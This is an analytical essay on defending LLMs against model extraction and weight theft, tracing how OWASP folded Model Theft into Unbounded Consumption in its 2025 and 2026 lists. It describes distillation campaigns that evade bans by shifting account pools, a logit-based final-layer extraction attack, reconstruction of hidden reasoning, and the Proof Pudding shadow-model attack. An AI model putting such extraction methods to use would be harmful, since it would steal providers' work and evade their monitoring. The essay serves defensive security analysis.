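**Rate limits** cap how many requests an account can make in a given time. They would have slowed the attack on the final layer, which took up to tens of millions of queries even for OpenAI's smallest models. They are less effective against a network of accounts. Spread evenly, Alibaba's 28.8 million exchanges come to about 26 per account per day, which an ordinary programmer could easily send. At its later peak, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from about 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 each, and a limit could have reduced that number. But an attacker can get more accounts, so a limit mostly makes the attack more expensive.

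**Extraction detection** looks for patterns across accounts, such as tens of thousands of near-identical requests for expert data analysis from coordinated accounts, any one of which would look innocent alone. OWASP suggests adversarial training for this, whereas Anthropic uses classifiers that examine traffic. Detection let Anthropic catch MiniMax while its campaign was still running and identify who was behind campaigns, which rate limits cannot do. It doesn't stop a determined company for long. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 Alibaba accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another pool.

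Detection also misses answers that someone else collected. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a grey market that sells Chinese customers access to Claude at 70% to 90% below the official price. The resellers cover part of their costs by selling conversation logs to AI developers. The customers may be students or programmers with no interest in copying Claude, so their requests look like normal use. Identity checks help somewhat, but Uren reports that agents in this market travel to poor countries to recruit real people who will pass the checks.

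**Restricting logits**, which the 2025 edition recommends, is a good defence against the attack on the final layer. Carlini and colleagues suggested that providers refuse requests that combine logit bias with log probabilities, since having both makes the attack ten times cheaper. Restricting logits has almost no effect on imitation. Copyists normally train on text anyway, because closed models rarely reveal their logits and different model families divide text into different tokens.

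Hiding the model's reasoning is the more relevant defense against imitation. Claude and Gemini now show customers a summary of the reasoning instead of the full text. This helps only partly. *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) used a separate model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from the visible answers of GPT-5.6-Luna, a closed model. A student model trained on the answers and the reconstructed reasoning beat one trained on the answers alone by 8.93 points on a test of school mathematics and by 6.40 points on a harder test.

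A provider can also make its answers less useful for training a copy. The US agencies recommend subtly altering the responses to suspected copyists, and Google says that its defences can make a student model worse. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) offers some support for this approach. After training on a teacher's reasoning, a student concentrated more on the same sentences as the teacher, so changing those sentences might disrupt what it learns. But the agencies also say that the Chinese companies test the answers they collect for tampering. If a provider wrongly suspects an honest customer, that customer pays for answers made worse on purpose.

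**Watermarking** is the only one of these controls that works after copying has happened, and it doesn't prevent it. A developer hides a statistical pattern in its model's text, which could help it show that a rival trained on that text if it ever saw the rival's training data. Stanford watermarked the output of Alpaca's public demo so that others could recognize it. The team acknowledged that people could get around the watermark once they had the weights or had trained their own model, and it had already published instructions for training one.

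## Where the 2025 and 2026 editions put model theft

OWASP dropped Model Theft as a separate entry in the next edition, the Top 10 for 2025, which it released in November 2024. Most of the entry's content moved to a new tenth entry, Unbounded Consumption, which is mainly about users who overload a model or run up its owner's bills. Unbounded Consumption also absorbed Model Denial of Service, which ranked fourth in 2023.

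### How OWASP chose the 2025 entries

In June 2024, OWASP (2024) asked its members to vote on 34 candidates for the new list. Model theft was not among them. Two candidates, Unrestricted Resource Consumption and Resource Exhaustion, covered the overuse that became the main subject of Unbounded Consumption. Another, Model Inversion, means reconstructing a model's training data from its answers, not stealing the model. Three candidates rewrote existing entries (Prompt Injection, Supply Chain Vulnerabilities and Overreliance), but none rewrote Model Theft.

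Members also voted on the existing entries. OWASP (2024) summarized the results in a July newsletter, reporting growing interest in agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) and in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a model looks up documents before it answers. Prompt injection remained a high priority, and members were more worried about attackers extracting system prompts, the hidden instructions that a developer gives a model. The newsletter doesn't include the results for Model Theft.

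The team planned to merge and narrow down the candidates by 1 August and publish on 1 October, but the schedule slipped. OWASP (2024) was still collecting votes until 15 October, with members choosing ten entries from 12. The summary of changes that accompanied the ballot doesn't mention theft. It lists Backdoor Attacks as a new entry and describes Insecure Plugin Design as re-emphasized. Neither has its own entry in the published edition, so the team evidently kept merging entries after the summary was written.

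None of the three newsletters explains why Model Theft lost its place. The most likely reason is space, since a list of ten has to drop an entry for each one it adds. The 2025 edition added two, System Prompt Leakage and Vector and Embedding Weaknesses (which covers RAG). Combining theft with denial of service and removing the entry on plugins freed the two places.

### What stayed and what went

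OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* lists seven examples. Four are about overuse: floods of inputs, inputs too long for the model, unusually demanding queries, and "denial of wallet", which means running up the bill on a service that charges by use. The other three are forms of theft.

| In the 2023 entry | In Unbounded Consumption (2025) |
| --- | --- |
| Intrusion into the model repository | No example, though controls on repositories remain |
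| Insider leak | No example, only a passing mention of "insider risks" |
| Shadow model built from crafted queries | Kept as "Model Extraction via API" |
| Extraction by many prompts on one topic | No separate example, but its "partial model" reappears under "Model Extraction via API" |
| Functional replication | Kept, without the concession that the research behind it was not an attack |
| Side channel | Kept, with the same odd link to input filters |
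| Supply-chain leak of model information | Gone |
| Regular audits of access logs | Monitoring for unusual resource use |

The last change matters because monitoring resource use doesn't catch every kind of theft equally well. It can reveal an account that sends millions of queries, but is much less likely to reveal an employee who copies the weights to a portable drive, because copying a file does not involve running the model.

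Access control, the central register of models and automated deployment remain as the last three of 15 controls. But the scenarios with the intruder and the disgruntled employee are gone, so a reader has to guess what these controls are for. The advice to limit the model's access to networks has a similar problem. In a sentence left over from the 2023 entry, OWASP calls it significant for "all common scenarios" because it covers insider risks, but there is no longer an insider scenario, and limiting what a model can reach does nothing against a flood of long inputs.

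The reading list changed the least. Eight of its ten references deal with theft or come from the old entry, including the article on the LLaMA leak, which did not involve overuse. One new reference is RAND's report on securing weights, which is mostly about stored files. Only two references are mainly about overuse. One is a paper on "sponge examples", inputs that make a neural network use as much energy and time as possible, and the other describes an incident at the software company Sourcegraph in which someone manipulated its API limits.

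The edition's most useful addition for model owners is the advice to limit logits and log probabilities, accompanied by a new reference to Carlini and colleagues' attack on the final layer. OWASP's wording is slightly off. It recommends restricting "the exposure of logit_bias and logprobs in API responses", but customers set logit bias in their requests. Providers therefore have to restrict the use of logit bias in requests as well as the information returned in responses.

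### Proof Pudding

Another new reference, Proof Pudding, shows that attacks of this kind are older than chatbots. The security researchers Will Pearce and Nick Landers carried out this attack on Proofpoint's email filter in 2019. The public catalogue of software flaws lists it as CVE-2019-20634.

Proofpoint's product scored incoming emails with a machine-learning model and wrote the scores into the message headers, where outsiders could read them. Pearce and Landers collected scored emails and trained a copy of the model on them. They then studied the copy to find which words made an email look safe or suspicious. An attacker who knew these words could write a malicious email that the real filter would let through.

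This is the kind of shadow model the 2023 entry described, and it was used as OWASP had warned, to prepare attacks on the original. The target was a classifier, not a language model, but its scores revealed much more than a decision to deliver or block would have, just as a language model's log probabilities reveal more than its text.

The 2025 edition also cites Proof Pudding under Sensitive Information Disclosure, in an example about badly configured outputs that expose proprietary algorithms. That entry therefore covers some of a model owner's secrets, but its examples concern what a model reveals in use, not files stolen from storage. The Supply Chain entry is about the integrity of models and data that a developer gets from others. It mainly addresses the risk of acquiring a tampered model, but a model owner also faces the risk of having a valuable model stolen.

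### Whether theft belongs with overuse

OWASP explains why it added the new entry, but not why it dropped the old one. It argues that attacks that disrupt a service, drain its owner's money or clone a model's behaviour "all depend on a common class of security vulnerability", in which an application lets users run excessive and uncontrolled inferences (runs of the model to produce an output).

This describes the largest copying campaigns well. An operator that needs millions of answers from Claude depends on Anthropic failing to limit its use, and better limits would make the campaign slower and more expensive.

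The "unbounded consumption" category describes smaller extraction attacks poorly, because neither the individual requests nor their total would be excessive. Stanford trained Alpaca on only 52,000 examples. Someone who collected that many over three months would send about 580 requests a day, fewer than a moderately busy customer-service chatbot sends.

The attack on the final layer fits the category only in that rate limits would have slowed it. An alarm for unusual spending would probably have missed it, because it cost as little as $4. The attack also depended on how much each response revealed, so OpenAI could block it by changing what the API offered, without reducing anyone's use.

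A leaked file does not fit the category at all. The people who downloaded LLaMA ran it on their own computers, where Meta could not impose a quota. Side channels also fit badly, because an attacker who measures a chip's power use may only have to do so while it processes other users' requests.

Copying a model also does its harm later than a denial-of-service attack does. A denial-of-service attack ties up processors, and the damage stops soon after the requests do. Copying harms the provider when the customer trains a model on the answers and uses it to compete, so slowing the requests only postpones the harm. A copyist who pays full price also brings in revenue, whereas a denial-of-wallet attack costs the provider money.

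Still, there is a good case for merging the two. OWASP says its main audience is the people who design and build "applications and plugins leveraging LLM technologies". Most of them have no weights of their own to lose. In a Gartner Peer Community poll of 169 people, only 4% chose Model Theft. The poll is weak evidence because it is undated and its respondents were self-selected, but it also supports the merger.

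For these developers, copying and overuse can be the same event. Suppose a shop puts a free chatbot on its website and pays an AI company for each answer. Someone could collect training data through the chatbot, and the shop would notice only that its bill had gone up. The AI company would lose the value of its model and the shop would lose money. A quota on the chatbot would help them both.

The case against merging is strongest for companies that train, fine-tune or host their own models. Their weights can be stolen, and the 2025 edition no longer describes how that might happen. It could also mislead them about the remedy, because the engineers who set API quotas often don't control access to storage. A company that has dealt thoroughly with "unbounded consumption" may still have left its model repository open to every employee.

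A heading also shapes what people take from an entry. *What You Must Know About the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, from the security company Tenable, presents Unbounded Consumption as an expansion of the old denial-of-service guidance and illustrates it with denial of wallet and demanding queries. SC Media, which covered the list in partnership with OWASP, did better by listing all three forms of theft and warning companies of risks to both the reliability of their service and their proprietary AI.

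On balance, it was reasonable for a list aimed at application developers to cover copying a model through an API under Unbounded Consumption, but not to leave the protection of stored weights there. Sensitive Information Disclosure would have been a better category for stored weights, because they are confidential business data and a company that owns a model would be more likely to look there.

### The 2026 edition

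The third edition came out in early August 2026, and OWASP (2026) describes it as grounded in thousands of real-world incidents. Earlier editions had rested on expert judgment. Steve Wilson, the list's founder, had promised more rigorous data three years before the release. In the announcement, he said the team had taken "an important step forward" by testing the community's expertise against the record (OWASP, 2026).

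Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an article by a company that sells security testing, explains the ranking method. The team gathered 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, and 6,639 of those incidents (86%) had enough detail to classify. The community's vote counted for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter.

The vote and the incident data ranked some risks very differently. Prompt injection came first in the vote but would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP says this is because teams work hard to prevent it, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. Misinformation, meaning false output that people or other software act on, ranked low in the vote and near the top in the incidents. Advait Patel, a cloud security engineer who created OWASP's DockSec tool, told ReversingLabs that the vote reflects what practitioners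 worry about, while the incidents show what has caused harm.

The new data probably helps very little with model theft, since many thefts involve no software flaw that a vulnerability database could record. Proof Pudding is an exception. It got a CVE number because Proofpoint's product displayed its scores, a flaw the company could fix.

Unbounded Consumption rose from tenth place to sixth. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that OWASP attributed the rise to the resources and costs of dealing with the problem, so theft does not seem to be the reason. Invicti says the entry now centres on cost asymmetry, where an attacker spends almost nothing to trigger computation that is expensive for the victim. A short prompt can make a reasoning model produce pages of text, or make an agent turn one request into dozens. Counting requests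 is therefore no longer enough, and OWASP now calls for token limits, spending caps, and automatic cut-offs for runaway agents.

Some of these measures would also hinder copying. A token limit restricts how much text a copyist can collect more precisely than a request limit does, particularly when each answer includes long reasoning. A spending cap is less useful because a well-funded copyist may be willing to pay. Copying also involves a cost asymmetry, since buying the answers costs less than developing the model that wrote them, and the copyist benefits from this even when the provider profits on every request.

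It is less clear how much of the old Model Theft entry survives in the 2026 text. Infosecurity Magazine reports that unbounded consumption can still lead to theft of intellectual property "through model cloning", listed after disruption and excessive cost. It also reports that OWASP still recommends request quotas and limits on the model's network access. So the entry still covers copying a model through its API, at least in its definition.

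Invicti's account of the entry does not mention theft, and neither does *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, an article by the security-training company HackerDNA that goes through all ten risks. None of the three articles mentions stolen weight files or says whether the controls on model repositories remain. These omissions suggest that people reading the list no longer notice model theft, but they don't prove that OWASP removed the controls, because articles of this length leave out most of them.

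Side channels may fit more naturally under Sensitive Information Disclosure, which HackerDNA says now includes leaks through timing and the length of the model's output. However, those leaks concern users' data, and the article does not connect them with recovering weights.

### Where model theft still has its own name

OWASP still uses the name Model Theft in its Machine Learning Security Top 10, a 2023 draft list for machine-learning systems in general. That list puts it in fifth place and defines it as an attacker gaining access to a model's parameters. MITRE ATLAS, the catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has one technique for extracting a model through its API and another for taking files by conventional hacking. The 2026 edition of the LLM list includes an appendix that maps each of its risks to ATLAS and eight other frameworks.

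RAND has also published a short guide, *Model Extraction*, that treats copying a model through queries as a separate threat. It rates the attack's difficulty as low to moderate and, like OWASP, links the risk to missing limits on API use.

OWASP's *4. Runtime conventional security threats* may be the most helpful treatment of model theft for a model owner. It is part of the AI Exchange, OWASP's separate guide to AI security. It distinguishes between leaks while a model is in use and leaks during development, because attackers gain access differently in each case. It also describes side channels correctly, without mentioning ways to get past input filters.

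Under the guide's test, the threat applies to a company if its model is a trade secret or is exposed to attacks through its inputs, which a stolen copy would help someone prepare. A firm that has fine-tuned a model on its own confidential records would meet the first condition. A firm that runs a freely available model without changes would have no secret to protect, and an attacker could download the same model.
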